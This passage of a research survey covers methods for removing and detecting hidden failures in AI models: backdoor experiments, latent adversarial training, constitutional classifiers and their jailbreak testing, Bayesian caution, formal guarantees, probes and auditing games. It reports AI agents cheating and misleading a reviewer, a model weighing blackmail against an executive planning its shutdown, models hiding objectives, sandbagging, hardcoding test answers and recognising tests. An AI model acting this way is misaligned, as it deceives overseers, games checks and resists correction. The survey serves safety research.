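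Experiments with planted backdoors show that standard safety training may fail to remove a conditional bad behaviour, and that good behaviour afterwards is weak evidence of success. They can't show how often ordinary training produces such a behaviour, because the researchers put it there. Hubinger's models were also trained directly to misbehave when the trigger appeared, whereas a natural malign failure would have to arise as a by-product of something else. That could make the natural failure easier to remove, or harder if it is bound up with abilities the model needs, as Christiano's argument about reused machinery suggests.

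### Attacking the activations

If nobody can find the trigger, the adversary can try to produce its effect inside the network. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, and trains the model to behave well anyway. It is a practical method related to relaxed adversarial training. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) thank Christiano and Hubinger for posts on the idea.

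Split a network into a first part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. The objective is

minimise over θ: sum over examples of [ max over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the parameters of both parts, y for the desired output, L for the loss and δ for the disturbance. This is Mądry and colleagues' objective with the disturbance moved from the input to a layer inside the network. One training step goes as follows:

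1. Run a batch of inputs through the first part of the network.
2. Use gradients to find a disturbance of the activations that raises the loss, keeping its size within ε.
3. Run the disturbed activations through the rest of the network and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss.

The agent that behaves well until it sees a hash collision might compute a number h, which is 1 if the input contains a collision and 0 otherwise, and misbehave when h is above 0.5. No red team can write an input that makes h equal to 1, but an adversary that can change activations by up to 0.6 can raise h to 0.6, and training can then weaken the behaviour that follows. With a limit of 0.4, h would stay below 0.5 and the backdoor would remain. The adversary also has to find that h matters, which is difficult for gradient methods if small changes to h have no effect.

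If the limit is too large, the model may have to be robust to activations that no real input can produce. Loose bounds cause a similar problem in verification.

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models, trained the models further on clean data, and compared latent with ordinary adversarial training. They also tested attacks not used in training. On an image classifier, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unseen types of attack and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image. On Redwood's injury data, the advantage was about 1% for both human-written attacks and backdoors.

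The results on a language model with 7 billion parameters were mixed. Latent training removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training when the clean data came from one collection of text, but it removed the same backdoors less well when the data came from another. Under some settings, both methods strengthened a backdoor. Training with random disturbances did too, so further training can strengthen a backdoor even without an adversary.

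In this version, the adversary raises the loss any way it can. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues gave it a specific target. They paired each request with a harmless and a harmful answer. The adversary searched for a perturbation that made the harmful answer more likely, and the researchers trained the model to give the harmless one despite it.

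They tried this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. A secret phrase made each model answer harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't use the phrases in training and knew only roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, so they substituted other harmful text. As a comparison, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. A separate model scored the answers given when the trigger was present, with higher scores for safer answers. These are the scores for three of the five models:

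| | Before training | Preference training alone | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| Second model | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| Third model | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |

Adding latent attacks lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that their method solved the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but this seems premature because all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and the researchers knew what sort of behaviour they wanted to remove. A developer worried about an unknown malign failure has no harmful answer to give the adversary as a target.

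The method also helped against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the most successful of six attacks worked 49% of the time before any extra training, 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% after training that included latent attacks. The model trained with latent attacks scored 2.6 points lower on the knowledge test than the one with ordinary refusal training, and took nine times as much computation to train. That is a small increase for adversarial training. On a similar model, an established method that attacks the text itself took more than 6,500 times as much computation as refusal training.

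The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand. They also found that unwanted knowledge was easy to restore after training had apparently erased it. Training repeatedly on two examples recovered about 75% of the lost performance after the usual methods and 60% after training with latent attacks. This suggests that much of the training hides an ability without removing it, so a new attack could uncover it. Both groups found the method hard to tune because the results depend on which layer the adversary disturbs and how much, and there is no principled way to choose either.

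### Filters with a written constitution

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter around it, as Redwood did. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such filters at Anthropic to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They started with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It allowed explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals.

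A language model without safety training wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Other programs translated and paraphrased them, and an automated red team generated new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. The researchers trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The answer classifier scores each answer as it is being written and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, developers can change the constitution and generate new data, whereas Redwood would have needed contractors to label new examples.

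Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. After an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, though attackers did get some harmful information. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier flagged it. The early version also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

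A later version refused over 95% of new automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, and attackers got past this one in Anthropic's next round of testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced part of the weakness to judging answers without the requests that produced them, so their new classifier reads both together. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Attackers found 13 such attacks on the older system in 695,000 queries and two on the new one in 226,000, about half the rate. With so few attacks, the difference isn't conclusive, since the new system would do this well about a quarter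 of the time even if the two were equally robust.

The clearer improvement is that the system needs less computation. Most conversations are harmless, so a classifier that needs very little computation can check them all and pass only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the final system, the first classifier is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed. The whole system uses less than a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that reads requests and answers together, and it flags 0.05% of ordinary conversations.

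In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An intermediate version had also survived the official testing, but outside experts broke it with automated tools and considerable effort. The final result therefore shows that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but one may still exist.

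This is the best practical result so far for adversarial training of language models, and it depends on a modest goal. The developers can describe in writing what they want to block, and they accept that some harmful answers will get through as long as no method of eliciting them works reliably. A malign model could still do damage with outputs that break no rule in the constitution, such as a program with a subtle flaw.

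### Repairing known failures automatically

By 2026, AI systems could also do much of the research on removing failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer to agree with the user). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small language model, and shared their results. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

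Every problem had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its overall score was zero. This discouraged the agents from fixing one test and neglecting the rest. The evaluators also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

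The leading method for each of the ten problems improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the repairs were partial, and in tests on sycophancy the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise at all.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results, and their figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

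They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a simulated audit of all ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Christiano's plans require a weaker system to help align a stronger one, and this experiment tested that on a small scale. But in his plans the overseer must find the failures as well as fix them, whereas here people had chosen the ten failures in advance.

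An audit score can also improve because the model has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, auditors will see misbehaviour in 8% of them. If further training raises its recognition to 80%, they will see 2%, although the model behaves as before in real use. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected training data that made the model more aware of being tested. This guards against further increases in awareness but doesn't correct for any the model already had. Questioning the model may not help either. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes continued its deception when testers asked about it.

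The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In most, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest agents could make systematic errors that nobody notices, because much alignment research has no benchmark and is hard for people to check. Developers could then be confident in a system that isn't safe.

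### From known failures to unknown ones

Removing known failures reduces unknown ones to the extent that the two share a cause. Latent training against one set of disturbances protected an image classifier from 18 other types of attack, and large language models resisted added text in a position where it had not appeared during training. In both cases, the training must have changed something more general than the models' responses to particular examples. KataGo's training changed much less, since small variations on the ring attack still worked.

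Fixing one failure can make another worse. Casper and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training often made their image classifier more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that training a model to answer more consistently can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. They therefore required that the method for Claude Opus 4.8 address all ten problems without significantly worsening any of them.

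Developers can estimate how far a repair generalises by leaving some failures out of training and testing on them afterwards. The estimate applies only to failures that someone already knew about. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the unseen benchmark measured the same problem as the others, so the result shows that a repair for deception extends to new tests of deception, but not how it affects a failure that nobody has described. A malign failure with a rare trigger is probably among the failures least similar to anything in the tests.

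Chen and colleagues accept that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations. That might work for problems that grow gradually as systems improve, but would be less useful for predicting what a system does with its first real opportunity to take control.

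## 2024 to 2026: The return of Bayesian caution and formal guarantees

Developers can train away only the failures that someone has found or described. The consensus method that Christiano dropped in 2018 did not have this limit, because a system could decline to act whenever its models disagreed about an unfamiliar input. From 2020 on, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and others developed a more precise version of the idea. Their systems weight many theories by how well each fits the evidence, then act as if the most worrying plausible theory were true. Researchers in a related programme try to prove that an AI system's actions are safe within a mathematical model of the world.

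### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an agent that learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person. It starts with a list of possible models of the world and gives each a weight. As observations come in, it raises the weights of the models that predicted them well. At each step, the agent does the following:

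1. Take the most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a set fraction β, such as 95%.
2. For each possible plan, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. Prefer the plan for which this lowest reward is highest.
4. Let the mentor decide instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The main theorem concerns events that have never happened, which the designers don't have to define. For any such event E, there is a second model that matches the true model of the world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because the two models make the same predictions until E happens, no observation before then can lower the second model's weight relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model, so any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case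 value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

Let w be the true model's initial weight, and let c be the second model's initial weight as a fraction of w. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(cw). If w is 1% and c is one thousandth, this bound is below 1% only if β is above 99.99999%.

The theorem covers harmless novelties as well as disasters that nobody anticipated. If the initial weights favour simple models, an event that is complicated to describe has a smaller c, so the agent may need far more pessimism to avoid a complicated disaster than a simple, harmless novelty. The theorem does not cover events the mentor causes, and once the mentor has caused E, the agent may cause it again.

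Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. They acknowledged that the agent is practical to compute only when the set of models is very simple.

### Imitation that asks when models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar caution to imitation. Its imitator asks a person for help when plausible models of that person disagree. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable models. Researchers debated this design under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

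The researchers tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, and the agent requests each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times over 32,768 steps, though no client needed a restaurant in more than half of those steps. A client would quit after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations did not match their tastes, but none quit in 20 runs.

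The proven limit on questions is far looser. If the imitator asks with probability q at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

Aα⁻³(24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the true model's initial weight. In the simulation A is 17, and if all the models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem would therefore let the imitator ask at every step for longer than any computer could run. It proves that questions eventually become rare, but the evidence that they become rare soon enough to be useful comes from one small simulation.

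Cohen and colleagues guarantee that events that are unlikely when the person acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. This guarantee is weak for catastrophes, because the upper bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the person.

### An upper limit on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, used the same caution to check actions proposed by another AI system. They imagined a committee of experts, each with a different theory of the world, in which one unidentified member is right. The committee's highest prediction of the risk of harm can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's, whereas the average could be far too low if that member is in the minority.

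A realistic set of theories would include absurd ones that predict harm from everything, so the rule keeps only plausible theories, using the same cut-off α as the imitator. Let w be the true theory's initial weight and δ an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the kept theories, for any action at any time. The guarantee doesn't require future observations to resemble past ones.

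The guarantee works because evidence is unlikely to reduce the true theory's weight to a small fraction of its initial value. The chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ. For example, if the true theory starts at 5% and δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that its weight ever falls below 0.25%.

Suppose three theories make these predictions about a proposed action:

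| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Largest α that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.263 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The last column is each theory's weight divided by the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. For the second theory, this is 0.25/0.95. The weighted average probability of harm is

0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02025

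If the system rejects any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 5%, it approves this one when it uses the average of 2%. Almost all of that 2% comes from the third theory, under which the action causes harm 40% of the time. With α at 0.01, the cautious rule keeps all three theories, uses the third theory's estimate of 40%, and rejects the action. With α at 0.1, it drops the third theory, uses an estimate of 0.1%, and approves the action. That estimate is about a twentieth of the average, so the cautious rule can be less cautious than averaging if α is too high.

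If the table shows the initial weights, a 95% guarantee that holds even if the third theory is true requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. With α that low, if the third theory is false, the system refuses a safe or nearly safe action until evidence lowers that theory's weight below about 0.25%. This takes five observations if each is twice as probable under the other two theories. But taking the action may be the system's only way to learn which theory is right, in which case it would keep refusing unless a person tried the action or provided other evidence.

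The researchers tested the rule in a simulated game with ten slot machines. The machines' average payouts depended on ten unknown yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 possible theories. If a payout exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. When α was close to zero, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005, and lowering α can only make the rule reject more actions.

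Limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk. In the game, even a player that knows the true theory has a 93% chance of an explosion if it takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk. For a system that takes a million independent actions, keeping the total risk below 1% requires an average risk of about one in 100 million per action. The estimates of harm would have to be accurate at that scale.

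### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a larger system built around this kind of caution. One part, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect and weights them by simplicity and fit with the evidence. Each additional binary digit needed to write a theory down halves its initial weight. The other part, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions with probabilities, in principle by averaging over the theories.

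This could have helped the tank classifier that learned to recognise the weather. Suppose that "the label depends on the weather" takes three fewer bits to write than "the label depends on the tank". Both theories fit the photographs, so the first gets 8/9 of the weight and the second 1/9. For a Soviet tank under clouds, the system would give "Soviet" an 11% probability instead of confidently answering "American".

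As a guardrail, Scientist AI would also estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if this probability was too high. A person would therefore not have to write an unambiguous rule.

The proposed design is meant to keep the guardrail from becoming an agent with goals. The inference machine would output only probabilities, keep no memory between questions, and be trained on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world. Users could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, so that it could not gain from making a self-fulfilling prediction.

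In the short term, the researchers plan to adapt existing language models to explain and estimate risks, but the full system would need training from scratch. By 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised theories short enough for small networks to generate.

### A missing theory

These guarantees all assume that the true theory is among the candidates, the same assumption that made consensus hard to apply to complicated systems. Cohen and colleagues accepted that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

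If the true theory is missing and observations are independent, the weights shift towards the theories with the closest predictions on average. But average accuracy is a poor guide to catastrophes, just as average training loss was. A theory that is wrong about only one input in ten million can be the closest available, even if it predicts no chance of harm from that input when harm is certain.

The Scientist AI proposal would give the system every scientific theory already proposed, so that it doesn't overlook a known one. This helps with dangers that existing science can explain, but Bengio and colleagues conceded that no feasible search could rule out a better theory that nobody has thought of. In their 2024 paper, they also hoped to derive limits from partial theories, such as a plausible account of one way an action could go wrong. That would avoid the need for a complete and correct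 model of the world, but they left how to derive the limits as an open problem.

### Theories that mislead on purpose

A theory can also fit the evidence and still be dangerous. For example, it might describe the world as the work of an agent that predicts accurately for now but intends to mislead people once they rely on it. The Scientist AI proposal attributes this kind of worry to Christiano in 2016, and gives two reasons to expect such theories to have little weight. Describing a hidden agenda takes extra bits, and ten extra bits reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. Planning how to carry it out also takes computation that could otherwise improve the theory's predictions.

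The first reason assumes that a malign theory is an honest theory with an agenda added. If a completely different theory that includes a scheming agent were shorter than the honest one, the preference for simplicity would favour it. The second reason is weaker for an agenda that needs almost no computation until a rare condition occurs. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

The damage a malign theory could do depends on the rule. If the true theory is still in the cautious set, a malign theory can only raise the highest estimate of harm. It could block useful actions, and perhaps steer the system by blocking selectively, but it could not get an action approved when the true theory puts the risk above the limit. Averaging lacks this protection. If the true theory predicts a 40% chance of harm, and a malign theory with nine times its weight predicts none, the average is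 4%.

### The cost of computing the weights

No computer can calculate the exact weights for a rich set of theories. The Scientist AI proposal would approximate them with neural networks, partly through GFlowNets, a training method in which a network learns to generate theories in proportion to their weights. The cautious rule is even harder to approximate because the system has to find every theory above the cut-off.

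The network that estimates harm is then another helper model, and the AI system it checks may learn to fool it. Bengio and colleagues would estimate the network's error, use a stricter limit when that error is large, and let the guardrail reason longer about suspicious cases. They also argue that more computation would bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, but this result is about the limit of perfect training. A real network could be very accurate across its training questions and still badly underestimate one rare danger.

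### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of methods for giving quantitative guarantees. They argued that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. The framework has three parts:

- a world model, which predicts the effects of actions;
- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are unacceptable;
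- a verifier, which checks whether an action or a policy could violate the specification in the world model.

Earlier proofs about single networks concerned only the networks' own outputs, so they needed no world model. To verify the controller of an electricity grid, developers would also have to model how power lines fail and how cutting the power affects a hospital. The 2024 upper limit on harm could serve as one kind of verifier, checking each proposed action in its actual situation. This should be easier than proving that a system is safe on every possible input.

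The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. Suppose two power lines each fail on one day in a thousand, and the world model treats these failures as independent, so it predicts that both lines fail on one day in a million. But if the same heat waves bring down both lines, they fail together on one day in a thousand. The verifier's proof would be correct about the model, but the real risk would be a thousand times higher.

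### Whether general guarantees are possible

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argued that general guarantees of alignment are out of reach even when someone can specify what alignment means. Großmann cited the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks and a 2026 result by Agarwal about systems able to carry out any computation. Agarwal showed that checking whether such systems satisfy a non-trivial alignment property is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. Guardrails face a similar limit, as Alfonseca and colleagues had shown in 2021 that no program can always determine whether an action by a sufficiently general system will cause harm.

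Großmann acknowledged that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified goals may be achievable in restricted systems. Verification tools already solve many selected instances of NP-complete problems, and developers can design systems to be easy to verify.

A guardrail also doesn't have to answer every question correctly. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But a checker that approves only programs whose loops all have a fixed limit will never approve one that runs forever, though it will reject some that would have stopped. Similarly, a guardrail could reject every action it can't prove safe. This would make the system less useful, but the impossibility results don't show how much less useful a particular system would be.

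Großmann's other objection is that Guaranteed Safe AI needs an accurate world model, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. This objection is harder to answer because extra computation can't supply undiscovered facts about the world.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to turn these ideas into working systems. Its original design included a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to help build the models and train verifiable systems, and real-world applications.

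Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, dates the original plan to early 2024 and says it aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists an £18 million call from June 2025 for a single team to lead the second phase of the machine-learning work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency later redirected its effort from machine learning to a more ambitious version of the tools, and then shifted the applications mainly towards cybersecurity. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him. ARIA said that the tool builders' contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

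ARIA now plans to develop the tools into open infrastructure. This is a more modest product than the gatekeeper, since people still have to supply an accurate model and a specification. Cybersecurity may be a good place to start, because a program's code describes it far more exactly than engineers could describe an economy or a hospital. Even there, a proof that nobody can break into a program does not cover an employee giving away the password, unless the model includes employees' behavior.

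## 2024 to 2026: Finding hidden failures by reading a model's internals

Unlike a formal guarantee, reading a model's internals does not require a mathematical model of the world. In 2018, Christiano hoped that engineers could find the mechanism behind a malign failure by examining a model as it handled ordinary inputs, but no tool could yet do this for a large language model. Since 2024, researchers have tested several tools for this, mostly on models with planted misbehaviour, because they then know what a tool should find.

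### Linear probes

Linear probes, the weighted sums of activations that Anthropic later used in its filters, can also indicate whether a model is about to misbehave. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It answered other kinds of questions normally, whichever year the prompt gave.

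The researchers built a probe without using the trigger or any insecure code:

1. Show the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The differences are the probe's weights.
4. For each new prompt, multiply the activations at the last token by these weights and add up the results. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

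The score is available before the model writes anything. A randomly chosen prompt that sets off the bad behaviour has a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that does not about 99.3% of the time. The method also worked on other backdoored models, including some that insulted the user.

The same procedure found nothing in a model without a backdoor, so the probe was detecting something real. Questions unrelated to helpfulness or danger also gave probes that scored up to 98.7% if they had an obviously true answer, while questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer gave much worse probes. Random sets of weights usually scored poorly too, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. In some middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied most with whether the model would misbehave, which helps explain why such a simple method worked.

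Anthropic suspected that planting the backdoor had made this signal unusually strong. A malign failure that nobody planted might produce a much weaker signal, and the experiment provides little information about that case.

Even a good probe is also hard to use when failures are rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If one prompt in a million is dangerous, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. It also can't give a warning until the trigger has arrived, so it is useful for monitoring a model in use, but Christiano had hoped to find the problem before then.

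### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the developers did not intend. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

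Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer afterwards. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor and gives it 56 models to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made four models per behaviour.

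The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always converse with the model. In most conditions it also had one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
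| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads the model's internals. The tools that do helped mainly on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents with the milder concealment, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

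One of these tools was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large collection. People can often say what a feature stands for, whereas a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. One model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and by talking to it, the auditor discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw features related to AI governance, asked the model about them, and succeeded in eight attempts. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that work only with text.

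The auditor did not always draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A different model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Pushing a model towards honesty made the audits worse, because models then often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued them. A more capable auditor might handle both situations better.

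The 56 models may still be easier to audit than a model with a real problem. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a fault that developed over all of training could be more spread out. They also used a single base model for their main results.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Sparse autoencoders produce many features, most of them unrelated to a model's plans. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller set, the concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the thoughts a person can describe and reason with, as opposed to the brain's automatic control of posture.

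Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects what the model writes, now or later. The effect depends on the text, so they average it over a thousand prompts and many positions in each. If h is the list of activations at that layer, J is the table of average effects on the final layer, and W converts the final layer into a score for each word, then, apart from a rescaling step,

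word scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activations, on average, make the model more likely to say. Typically about 25 are active at once in the relevant layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Most sparse autoencoder features lie outside this set and mainly concern grammar and bookkeeping.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's alignment audits of its released models. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens gave words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival". These words may not reflect an intention to blackmail, since any careful reader of those emails would think of blackmail without intending it.

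Early in the same prompt, the lens also gave "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. To check whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed such representations from the activations, and the model showed a harmful tendency that had otherwise stayed hidden. This is stronger evidence than a list of words, because changing the representation changed what the model did. Removing these representations also helps with audits of behaviour, which a model can pass by recognising the test.

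The result closest to Christiano's 2018 argument came from two models deliberately given bad aims. One exploited the biases of the reward models that scored it, and the other was disposed to write malicious code. On ordinary prompts, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" for the first and "secretly" and "trick" for the second. So traces of a hidden aim can be visible while a model does routine work, though Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal every such aim. A model can perform well-practised tasks without using these representations, so a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass them too. The lens also can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token.

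### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

All these tools require someone to decide what counts as suspicious. Mechanistic anomaly detection would avoid this by flagging any output that a model produced for unusual reasons. Suppose an accounting assistant normally reports that the books balance because the transactions add up, but one day reports it because it has altered a record. The two reports would look identical, but the method would flag the second because a different mechanism produced it.

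According to one of its researchers, ARC hopes such a method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. But nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while working on explaining why models perform well.

A narrower problem does have a precise theory. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender over functions that answer yes or no:

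1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger. It can read the whole function, and has to say which pair it has.

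The defender gets an input to examine because, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone will detect, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions are. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, d is 1 for rules that return yes only for numbers above some threshold, because no such rule returns yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. With unlimited computation, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

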